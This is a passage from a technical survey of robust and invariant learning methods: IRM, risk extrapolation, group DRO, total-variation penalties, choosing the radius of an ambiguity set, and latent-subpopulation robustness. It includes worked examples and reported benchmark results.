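minimise over Φ: Σ_i [ R_i(Φ) + λ (d/dw R_i(wΦ) at w = 1)² ].

For a convex loss, the derivative is zero in environment i exactly when multiplying every prediction by the same factor cannot lower the risk there.

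In the X1–X2 example, half the derivative is b² − σ²B, where B = (a + b)(1 − a − b) + b(1 − b). This is zero for two different values of σ² only if b² and B are both zero, so the coefficients must be (0, 0) or (1, 0). Their total risks are 60 and 30, so (1, 0) solves the constrained problem.

A finite λ can leave the solution far from that point. If a is chosen to minimise the penalty for a given b, the sum of squared derivatives is only 0.8b⁴, which is tiny for small b, whereas the risk falls in proportion to b. The minimiser of the IRMv1 objective still has a coefficient on X2 of about 0.46 at λ = 100, about 0.12 at λ = 10,000, and about 0.06 at λ = 100,000, the value used in the paper's sample code for similar data.

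### When the constrained problem has a solution

Let w range over a compact set W, and let the parameters φ of the representation range over a compact set K. Suppose there are finitely many environments, every risk R_i(w, φ) is continuous, and at least one pair (w, φ) satisfies the constraints. Then the bilevel problem has a solution.

A pair (w, φ) is feasible when R_i(w, φ) ≤ R_i(w′, φ) for every i and every w′ in W. For a fixed i and w′, both sides are continuous in (w, φ), so the pairs that satisfy the inequality form a closed set. The feasible set is the intersection of these closed sets, so it is closed, and it is compact because it lies in W × K. The total risk is continuous, so by Weierstrass's theorem it has a minimum on the feasible set.

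The set of feasible pairs is non-empty if w is linear and the representation can be zero, because every w gives the same prediction when the representation is zero. A solution therefore exists, but it may not be useful.

Making W compact can also make a predictor feasible when it is not invariant. In the example, let w be a number between −2 and 2, and let the representation be 0.476 × X2. Without the bound, the best w is 2 in the first environment and 2.05 in the second. Since 2.05 is out of range, w = 2 is the best allowed value in both, and the pair is feasible. Its risks are about 0.95 and 1.00, so it beats the invariant predictor in the bounded problem, even though the regression on X2 differs between the environments. Fixing w = 1 and requiring the derivatives to be zero avoids this. If the derivatives are continuous in φ, the feasible set is again closed and the same proof applies.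 IRMv1 has no constraint, so continuity and a compact K are enough.

The remaining assumption, that a feasible pair exists, is fragile when the risks are estimated from samples. Let c_1 and c_2 be the sample averages of X1 times the noise in Y in the two environments. To leading order, setting both empirical derivatives to zero near (1, 0) requires b² = 2c_1 − c_2. Since 2c_1 − c_2 has mean zero, it is negative in about half of samples, and then only predictors close to zero satisfy the constraints. When it is positive, b can be large. With a million examples per environment, the standard deviation of 2c_1 − c_2 is about 0.028, which corresponds to b ≈ 0.17. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, likewise describe IRM as extremely fragile to sampling, because a predictor that is invariant in the population need not be invariant in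 the sample.

### Negative weights

Risk extrapolation keeps the minimax form but enlarges the opponent's choices. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, let each weight fall as low as a limit λ_min, which may be negative, while the weights still sum to one. To find the worst case for m environments, write q_i = λ_min + t_i, with every t_i ≥ 0 and Σ_i t_i = 1 − mλ_min. Then

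Σ_i q_i R_i = λ_min Σ_i R_i + Σ_i t_i R_i.

The opponent does best by giving all of the t_i to the environment with the highest risk, so the extrapolated risk is

(1 − mλ_min) max_i R_i + λ_min Σ_i R_i.

Setting λ_min = 1/m gives the average risk, and λ_min = 0 gives group DRO. As λ_min goes to minus infinity, the objective forces the risks to be equal. For two environments, the formula equals ½(R_1 + R_2) + (½ − λ_min)|R_1 − R_2|. This is the robust risk for a TV ball of radius r = ½ − λ_min around equal weights, with the formula extended past r = ½ when λ_min is negative.

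Some negative weights describe real populations. If 10% of patients in one hospital and 40% in another are elderly, and the two groups of patients are otherwise alike, the weights (−1, 2) describe a hospital where 70% of patients are elderly. The weights (−3, 4) would give 130%, which no population can have.

With finitely many environments, a compact parameter set and continuous risks, a solution still exists, because the objective is a continuous function of the risks. Lower semicontinuous risks are no longer enough. For θ in [0, 1], let R_1 = 1 and let R_2(θ) = 1 − θ for θ > 0, with R_2(0) = 0. At λ_min = −1 the objective is twice the larger risk minus the smaller one. It equals 1 + θ for θ > 0 and 2 at θ = 0, so no θ attains its infimum of 1. Group DRO has a solution for the same risks.

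The objective can also be non-convex even when every risk is convex. Suppose θ is a real number, R_1 = 3 because of unavoidable noise, and R_2(θ) = θ². For any negative λ_min, the objective falls as |θ| increases from 0 to √3 and then rises, so the solutions are θ = √3 and θ = −√3. Compared with θ = 0, extrapolation raises the risk in the second environment from 0 to 3 without reducing the risk in the first.

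The X1–X2 example shows the same sensitivity to noise. With λ_min = −1, the worst-case weights are (−1, 2), which correspond to a real environment with σ² = 30, and the coefficient on X2 rises to 0.968. As λ_min decreases further, the coefficient and both risks approach 1, since the error from using X2 alone has the same variance in both environments. Extrapolation therefore moves the solution away from the predictor that IRM is designed to find. Krueger and colleagues prove that equalising the risks recovers the causal coefficients of a linear model if the training environments include three different interventions on each feature. But they hold the noise in Y fixed in the proof, and extrapolation performed poorly in their experiments when that noise varied.

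V-REx, the practical version of risk extrapolation, penalises the variance of the risks across training environments. It has an advantage over IRM when the distribution of the features changes but the outcome depends on them in the same way everywhere. The full set of features already satisfies IRM's constraint in that case, so IRM gives no reason to depart from average-risk training. A model with limited capacity may still do badly on feature values that are rare in training, and comparing risks across environments can reveal this.

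### Evidence and objections

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The label records whether the digit is at least 5, with a quarter of the labels flipped. Colour agrees with the label in 80% and 90% of images in the two training environments but in only 10% of test images. A model that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. Krueger and colleagues added their own method and group DRO to the comparison.

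| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average-risk training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Group DRO | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| Average-risk training on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

Group DRO relies on colour because colour is the better predictor in both training environments, and hence in all their mixtures. IRM and V-REx have a large advantage, but Krueger and colleagues mark some of their results as tuned on the test set. They also evaluated V-REx on DomainBed, a benchmark suite, choosing the settings using only data from the training environments. On its version of Colored MNIST, average-risk training scored 52.0%, IRM 51.8% and V-REx 52.1%. On PACS, a set of images in several styles, the scores were 85.7%, 84.4% and 85.8%. The two sets of Colored MNIST figures are not directly comparable because the protocols differ, but the advantage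 disappeared when the settings were chosen without data from the test environment.

Kamath and colleagues show that part of the difficulty comes from the fixed number w. They reduce Colored MNIST to two binary features. The first disagrees with the label at the same rate in every environment, and the second at a rate that varies. When the first rate is 0.1 and the second is 0.2 and 0.25 in the training environments and 0.9 in the test environment, full IRM finds the right predictor, with a test loss (half the squared error) of 0.18. Average-risk training, which has no constraint, has a test loss of 0.28, and IRM with a scalar w does worse, at 0.38.

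Adding more training environments would not help. The scalar condition requires the mean of f² to equal the mean of fY, where f is the prediction. In this family both means are linear in the varying rate, so a predictor that satisfies the condition at two rates satisfies it at every rate, including 0.9. Full IRM is stricter because it compares the mean outcome separately for each value of the representation.

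Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, show that even the exact constraint can fail to exclude predictors that use changing features when there are too few environments. In their model, some normally distributed features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, while d others have means that change between environments. If the observed data are a linear function of all these features, the IRM solution is the best invariant predictor if and only if there are more than d environments, apart from degenerate cases. With d or fewer, some predictor that uses the changing features satisfies the constraint and has lower risk than the best invariant predictor.

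The constraint can accept features whose relation to the label changes between environments. Suppose there are two such features and two training environments. Given the label, the features are uncorrelated with unit variance, and their means are (1, 0) times the label in one environment and (0, 1) times the label in the other. Their sum has the label as its mean and a variance of 2 in both, so the best coefficient on the sum is the same and the constraint accepts it. In a new environment with means (−1, 0) times the label, the sum's mean is the negative of the label, so the same coefficient predicts in the wrong direction. Arjovsky and colleagues' sufficient condition requires about 100 environments for 100 observed features and a representation of rank 10, although two or three were often enough in their experiments.

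If the data are a non-linear function of the features, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that nearly satisfies the penalised problem and still fails. It ignores the changing features near the training data and uses them everywhere else. With 100 changing features, it can match the invariant predictor on all but about four in a million training examples. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves almost entirely like a predictor trained on average risk, and if the correlations also reverse strongly enough, it is wrong on more than 97% of cases. The theorem establishes that such a predictor exists, but not that gradient descent finds it.

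Better optimisation and different penalties have closed some of the gap. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports a synthetic regression where the test risk is 0.46 for an oracle and 1.37 for average-risk training. IRMv1 reached 1.00 with one optimisation method and 0.62 with another, and a reciprocal version of the penalty reached 0.54 and 0.46.

Recent work treats invariance as one assumption among several. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example with three classifiers. The first uses only the direct causes of the outcome and has 20% error in both training domains and in the target domain. The second uses only an effect of the outcome, and its error is between 3% and 5% in all three domains because the mechanism that produces this effect does not change. The third combines the causes with an unstable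 feature, and its error rises from 1% and 4% in the training domains to 49% in the target. Low risk in a new domain therefore depends on which mechanisms stay fixed, and using only causes can lead to higher error than necessary. Jalaldoust and colleagues use a causal diagram to state which mechanisms may change, then bound the worst risk consistent with the diagram and the training data.

Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, observe that methods of this kind, IRM and risk extrapolation included, rely on differences between observed environments, and that recovering the causal predictor takes further conditions. They also describe a method, DRIG, that attaches a guarantee to negative weights in linear models. Its objective is

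R_0 + γ Σ_i ω_i (R_i − R_0),

where R_0 is the risk in a reference environment and the ω_i are non-negative weights that sum to one. For γ > 1, the reference risk gets a negative weight unless it also appears in the sum. If every environment has at least as much noise as the reference in every direction, the objective equals the largest risk over a set of stronger interventions. In the X1–X2 example, with σ² = 10 as the reference, all the weight on the other environment and γ = 2, this set allows σ² to rise to 30 but keeps the noise in X2 at 1. The guarantee covers only the directions of change that the training environments reveal, so the noise of variance 100 lies outside it.

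### Penalties that measure the variation of a function

A recent line of work describes IRM's penalty as a total variation. Here the phrase means the total variation of a function, not TV distance. For a differentiable function of one variable, this is the integral of |f′|, so a function that rises from 0 to 3 and then falls to 1 has total variation 5. None of the results below concerns a ball of mixtures or its radius.

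Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, let the environment determine w and average over environments. The IRMv1 penalty then becomes the average of |∇_w R|², which they call a total variation based on the L² norm. They prove that this average and the average risk are well defined if there is a measure over the environments, w is a measurable function of the environment, the risk and its gradient are suitably integrable, and the representation is uncorrelated with the environment. The last condition, under which the environment affects the risk only through w, assumes much of the invariance that training is supposed to produce.

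They also propose a second penalty, the square of the average of |∇_w R|. It admits more functions, and in image processing the corresponding term preserves sharp edges. For the robust predictor in the X1–X2 example, the derivatives in the two environments are 0.907 and 0, so the first penalty is 0.41 and the second is 0.21. With finitely many environments, both penalties use the gradient at finitely many values of w, so neither measures how the risk varies between those values.

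Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, let an opponent with parameters Ψ choose the penalty weight. Their objective is

g(Ψ, Φ) = average risk + λ(Ψ, Φ) × penalty(Φ),

which Φ minimises and Ψ maximises. The penalty is never negative, so the opponent always chooses the largest weight available for the current Φ. If the weight had no upper limit, the worst case would be infinite wherever the penalty is positive, and the problem would become a constrained one again.

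They call a pair (Ψ*, Φ*) a semi-Nash equilibrium if Φ* solves the minimax problem, meaning that it minimises the maximum of g over Ψ, and Ψ* attains that maximum for Φ*. A saddle point would also require Φ* to minimise g when Ψ* is held fixed. In the earlier tanh example, θ = 0 with equal weights is a semi-Nash equilibrium but not a saddle point. Their Theorem 2 states that every solution is a semi-Nash equilibrium if the functions involved are continuous and the parameters lie in a closed, bounded set. This follows almost directly from the definition, because the assumptions ensure that the maximum over Ψ exists.

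The convergence theorem guarantees that the iterates converge, but not that they converge to a solution. The algorithm normalises each gradient and takes a step of length 1/k^p at iteration k, with p > 1. These lengths have a finite sum, so the iterates must converge whatever function the algorithm is minimising. For example, if the function is θ², the starting point is θ = 10 and p = 2, the steps add up to π²/6 ≈ 1.64. The iterates therefore converge to about 8.36, where the gradient is still 16.7. The stated complexity bound counts the iterations until the remaining movement is below a tolerance, and does not measure the distance to a solution.

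Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning Under Mixed Shifts*, combine an invariance penalty with reweighting inside each environment. Their opponent cannot change the environments' shares but can give more weight to difficult examples within each one, the reverse of what an environment-level ball allows. The objective is

average weighted risk + λ × average |derivative of the weighted risk| − β × average KL divergence,

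where the KL term discourages concentrated weights. If the penalty is left out and the losses are fixed, the worst case in an environment is β log of the average of exp(loss/β). For two examples with losses 0 and 1 and β = 1, this is 0.62, between their mean of 0.5 and their maximum of 1.

Their existence theorem assumes compact parameter sets, continuity, positive weight in every environment and a bounded λ. Under these assumptions, a solution exists by the theorems of Berge and Weierstrass. A separate theorem again uses summable steps and proves only that the iterates converge to some limit.

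They tested the components on synthetic data in which the spurious feature agrees with the label in most training examples and disagrees in most test examples, while the noise in the features increases. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over three random seeds.

| Version | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 68.44 | 70.48 | 73.56 |
| Penalty computed on unweighted risks | 60.52 | 65.00 | 70.32 |
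| Weights normalised across all environments | 64.06 | 68.29 | 72.47 |
| No KL term | 62.95 | 68.40 | 72.19 |

The largest gain, 7.92 points in the hard setting, comes from using the same weighted risk for the prediction loss and the penalty. But the version with unweighted penalties also had an effective sample size of only 8% of the full sample, against 70% for the full method, so part of the gain may come from more evenly spread weights.

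## Choosing the radius, and what the guarantee covers

Robust training gives the modeller an upper bound on the model's risk in use. Let q be the weighting of the environments in deployment, suppose that the distribution within each environment stays as it was in training, and write V_r(θ) for the robust risk of θ over the environment-level ball of radius r around p. Then

if TV(q, p) ≤ r, Σ_i q_i R_i(θ) ≤ V_r(θ).

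The bound follows immediately because q belongs to the ball and V_r(θ) is the supremum over the ball. It holds for every θ, so it applies even if the optimiser stopped early or the minimax problem has no solution. The minimiser of the robust risk has the smallest such bound, as Zhou and Liu (2026) point out for a related family of balls in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*.

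The bound weakens gradually outside the ball. If TV(q, p) = r + δ and every risk lies between 0 and M, then

Σ_i q_i R_i(θ) ≤ V_r(θ) + δM.

The proof uses the same step as the stability bound for the optimal value. The point at distance r from p on the line segment from p to q lies in the ball, and moving the remaining distance δ to q raises the risk by at most δM.

Since the robust risk is concave in the radius, the robust risk's slope at r can replace M in the bound. This slope is the optimal λ of the linear-programming dual. In the four-environment example with r = 0.75, the robust risk is 0.84 and the slope is 0.4. For a mixture at distance 0.85, the bound is 0.94 with M = 1 and 0.88 with the slope, which is the true worst case at that distance.

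Even when the bound holds, another model may perform better than the robust model under q. In the hospital example with r = 0.3, the robust choice is model B, whose robust risk is 0.231. If the patient mix then stays the same, model B's error rate is 0.216, within the bound, but model A's is 0.190.

### Three sources of error

In practice the modeller has only estimates of the risks, and the deployment distribution D may not be a mixture of the training environments at all. For a loss between 0 and M and any weighting q,

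E_D ℓ(θ) ≤ V̂_r(θ) + δM + ε + γM.

Here V̂_r is the robust risk computed from the estimated risks, δ is how far q lies outside the ball (0 if it lies inside), ε is the largest error in any estimated R_i(θ), and γ is the TV distance between D and the mixture Σ_i q_i P_i. In the proof, replacing D with the mixture changes the expected loss by at most γM, the extension above contributes δM, and replacing the true risks with estimates changes every weighted average by at most ε.

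Increasing r shrinks δ but not the sampling error ε, which depends on the amount of data in each environment. For a fixed model and n_i held-out examples from environment i, Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − α, all m estimates are within M √(ln(2m/α) / (2n_i)) of the true risks. With four environments, α = 0.05 and risk measured as error rate (so M = 1), the bound is 0.016 for an environment with 10,000 examples and 0.16 for one with 100.

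A larger radius can make sampling error matter more. In the four-environment example, the 0.1 error in environment 4's estimated risk moves the robust risk by 0.025 at r = 0.15 and by the full 0.1 at r = 0.9.

Choosing θ on the same data adds to the error. Zhou and Liu bound this effect for data-level balls whose divergence grows like the k-th power of the probability ratio, with k > 1, which excludes total variation. Their bound on the excess robust risk falls as n^(−(k−1)/(2k)). Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data for the χ² divergence (k = 2) and close to four times as much for very large k.

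The hospital example also shows why no radius removes the γ term. Model B's error rate is at most 0.25 in every hospital, so its robust risk cannot exceed 0.25 at any radius. Suppose that 20% of future patients come from a new hospital where model B misdiagnoses 60% of them, and the others arrive in the reference proportions. Its overall error rate is then 0.8 × 0.216 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.293, which is above that limit. A data-level ball with r = 0.2 covers this case, with a bound of 0.416, but it ranks the two models just as plain averaging does.

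A different ambiguity set is suitable when each source approximates the whole target population rather than being one part of it. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* puts a ball around each source and keeps only the distributions that lie in every ball. For samples with outliers, it suggests a TV ball whose radius reflects the fraction of outliers. If two sources give disease rates of 0.30 and 0.45, and each may be 10% contaminated, the true rate must lie between 0.35 and 0.40. For some Wasserstein balls, however, even deciding whether the intersection is empty is NP-hard.

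### Estimating the radius from data

Suppose that the modeller observes which environment each of n deployment cases comes from. The outcomes are not needed. Let q̂ be the observed shares, and use them as the centre of the ball. Each q̂_i has standard deviation √(q_i(1 − q_i)/n), and a mean absolute error is at most the standard deviation, so

E TV(q̂, q) ≤ ½ Σ_i √(q_i(1 − q_i)/n) ≤ ½ √((m − 1)/n).

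The second step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the fact that Σ_i q_i² is at least 1/m. With five environments and 500 cases, the expected error is at most about 0.045.

A radius equal to the expected error would often be too small. Changing one case changes the TV distance by at most 1/n, so McDiarmid's inequality applies, and with probability at least 1 − α the distance is at most

½ √((m − 1)/n) + √(ln(1/α)/(2n)).

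For five environments, 500 cases and α = 0.05, this radius is about 0.10, and it halves with 2,000 cases. Farokhi uses a similar formula, √(max{m, 2 ln(2/α)}/n), which gives 0.12 here. He proves that with his radius, the true expected cost of the robust decision is no higher than the optimal robust value, with probability at least 1 − α.

### Judging future shift

These formulas cover only the population that supplied the cases. If the cases come from the training data, the radius covers error in the estimated training mix but not later changes in the mix. With 100,000 training examples from five environments, the 95% radius is 0.007, even if a new clinic is about to redirect a tenth of the patients.

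The modeller therefore has to add an allowance for future shift. By the triangle inequality, a radius equal to the sampling radius plus the largest expected shift is enough, which gives about 0.107 in this case. Judging the largest expected shift is fairly concrete, because TV distance is the share of cases that move between environments. A hospital group could estimate that shift from past records by computing the TV distance between each year's patient shares and the previous year's and taking the largest, assuming that future changes will be no bigger.

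Choosing a large radius to be safe can increase the risk in deployment, as the earlier example with risks θ² and (θ − 1)² and p = (0.8, 0.2) shows. The robust solution in that example is θ = 0.2 + r, up to a limit of 0.5. If environment 2 has share w in deployment, the best parameter is θ = w, and any other θ increases the risk by (θ − w)². The table gives this excess for three radii and three deployment shares.

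| Radius r | Solution θ | Excess if w = 0.15 | Excess if w = 0.25 | Excess if w = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0900 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.1225 | 0.0625 | 0 |

If the share rises only to 0.25, the excess with r = 0.3 is 25 times that of average-risk training. Robust training can do worse even when the radius is correct. For example, a radius of 0.05 covers a fall in the share to 0.15, but the robust model was trained for a rise, so it does worse than the average-risk model.

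*Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (2026) makes the related objection that the set of all mixtures, as used in group DRO, gives the modeller no way to adjust how conservative it is and can lead to solutions that are too cautious.

### When the environments have no labels

Sometimes nobody has recorded which environment an example belongs to, or the law forbids it. US lenders, for instance, may ask applicants about race only to show compliance with anti-discrimination rules. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, replace the list of environments with a minimum size. They write the distribution of the features as

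P_X = αQ_0 + (1 − α)Q_1, with α ≥ α_0,

and minimise the highest risk over every subpopulation Q_0 that fits this description. The distribution of the outcome given the features must be the same in all of them.

Every such Q_0 lies within TV distance 1 − α_0 of P_X, because Q_0 − P_X = (1 − α)(Q_0 − Q_1). But the set of such Q_0 is smaller than the TV ball of that radius, since no kind of case can be more than 1/α_0 times as common under Q_0 as under P_X.

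The worst-case risk is the CVaR, at level α_0, of the conditional risk, which is the expected loss given the features. Using the conditional risk instead of the loss itself prevents the opponent from selecting individuals who happened to have a high loss. Suppose two kinds of patient are equally common and a model misdiagnoses 20% of the first kind and 40% of the second. For α_0 = 0.3, the worst subpopulation consists of patients of the second kind and has risk 0.4. If the opponent could select patients by outcome, it could fill the whole 30% with misdiagnosed patients and raise the risk to 1.

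The difficulty is that most feature values occur only once in a dataset, so the conditional risk is not directly observable. Writing c(x) for it, Duchi and colleagues use the identity

E[max(c(x) − η, 0)] = sup over h of E[h(x)(ℓ − η)],

where h takes values between 0 and 1. On a finite sample, an unrestricted h could still single out unlucky examples. They therefore require h to be smooth, so that similar people get similar weights, and they replace the expectation on the left with a p-norm, 1 < p ≤ 2, to obtain an upper bound on the risk. A constant L controls the smoothness. Setting L = 0 gives ordinary training, and an infinite L lets the opponent weight each example separately.

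Duchi and colleagues assume that the data and losses are bounded, and that the loss and conditional risk are Lipschitz in the features. With d features, the learned model approaches the optimum of this upper bound at the rate n^(−(p−1)/(d+1)). For p = 2 and d = 10, halving the error bound takes 2,048 times as much data. They think this rate is too pessimistic, and in simulations with 10 features their method clearly beat ordinary training once there were about 500 examples.

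The minimum size α_0 has to be guessed, like the radius. In a simulation where the minority made up 15% of the population, a model trained with α_0 = 0.3 had a loss within 1.2 times that of an oracle that knew the groups, across worst-case groups of various sizes. Ordinary and example-level robust training had substantially higher losses in small groups.

Unmeasured factors can violate the assumption about outcomes. In data on reoffending, for example, income may affect the outcome and differ between racial groups. If knowing the unmeasured factor would change the conditional risk by at most some amount, the worst-case risk rises by at most that amount, because a CVaR cannot rise by more than the largest rise in the values it averages.

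*Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, an earlier version of the same work, tests its method on predicting reoffending. The researchers trained with α_0 = 0.4 and looked at seven attributes, such as being young or female. For each attribute, they took the higher of the error rates for people with and without it. With ordinary training, this rate was 44.6% for youth and about 38% for the other six. The p = 2 version of example-level robust training raised these rates by 3 to 10 percentage points. With L = 0.001, the paper's method lowered six of the seven rates by 1.1 to 2.6 points, with uncertainties of about one point. With L = 100, it raised all seven by 2.7 to 10.1 points. The method doesn't require the modeller to label environments, but the modeller has to decide which people count as similar.

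### Balls around mixing weights

Several recent methods keep labelled sources and restrict the weights to a neighbourhood of a reference. The method closest to the environment-level ball comes from reinforcement learning. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the next state follows a mixture of known distributions with unknown weights, and restrict those weights to a TV, KL or χ² ball around reference weights. In their example with two distributions and three states, every mixture with weights in a TV ball of radius 0.125 lies within a ball of radius 0.1 on the next-state distribution, but that larger set also contains distributions that no weighting produces.

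For all three distances, the bound on the gap between the learned policy and the best robust one shrinks as one over the square root of the number of recorded trajectories. The total-variation bound does not depend on the radius, but the KL bound grows as the radius shrinks and can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) use Euclidean distance between weightings in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. They estimate how the label depends on the input in each source, mix these estimates, and let the distribution of target inputs vary within a small Wasserstein ball. With ten equally weighted sources, a Euclidean radius of 0.2 lets the opponent move 0.32 of the total weight if five sources lose equally and five gain equally, but only 0.14 if the weight moves from one source to another. (The second move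 is also capped at 0.1, the weight of the source that loses it.) A TV ball limits the total weight moved, regardless of how many sources are involved.

In their tests on spurious correlations, the sources were ten random subsamples of three groups. The target was the fourth group, from which the method used only unlabelled images. The table gives target accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored MNIST |
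|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 48.4 | 35.5 | 0.9 |
| Group DRO without target data | 61.4 | 63.0 | 3.4 |
| New method, radii chosen without target labels | 83.3 | 76.0 | 4.9 |
| New method, radii chosen with ten labelled target images per class | 87.3 | 85.0 | 7.5 |
| Group DRO with labelled target data | 90.6 | 89.3 | 73.1 |

Using a few labels to choose the radii improved results by up to nine points. On Colored MNIST the method failed with or without them, probably because every source model had learned to rely on colour, so a mixture of them did too. In separate tests on digits, accuracy varied little with the radius of the weights, and the paper recommends a large one when there is no prior knowledge. But the sources in those tests were also random subsamples of one dataset, so the results are weak evidence about environments that really differ.

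GUARD, the method in *Guided Uncertainty-Aware Robust Domain Transfer* (2026), also accounts for sampling error. It keeps the target's features fixed and mixes the target's outcome distribution with those of the sources. Under squared loss, the best linear coefficients for a mixture are then the average of the separate coefficient vectors, weighted as in the mixture. GUARD favours mixtures whose coefficients are close to the target's and have low estimated variance, so a small, noisy source has less influence than it would in group DRO.

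### Learned environments

In *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025) generate environments by transforming the training data, for example by rotating or recolouring images, and learn a distribution Π over the transformations together with the model. For losses between 0 and 1, they prove that the risk under any other distribution G with KL(G‖Π) ≤ ρ is at most the average risk under Π plus √(ρ/2), plus a term for sampling error. The √(ρ/2) term is another form of the deployment guarantee, because any such G is within TV distance √(ρ/2) of Π by Pinsker's inequality. For example, a KL radius of 0.02 corresponds to a TV distance of at most 0.1.

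The guarantee is centred on the learned distribution Π, which may be far from the deployment distribution. Training minimises the objective over both Π and the model, and only a KL penalty keeps Π near a distribution chosen in advance.

On Colored MNIST, the adaptive version of IRM reached 72.3% worst-case accuracy, compared with 66.8% for IRM on the usual two environments and 72.2% for IRM on two better-chosen ones. On rotated digits it reached 94.2%, compared with 65.8% for ordinary IRM, but it could train on all five test rotations and ordinary IRM trained on only two. Adaptive group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 86.0% to 87.8% with a ResNet50 network and left it at 78.0% with the smaller ResNet18. The user still has to supply the family of transformations, so a model trained on rotations and colours has no guarantee against other changes, such as different handwriting.
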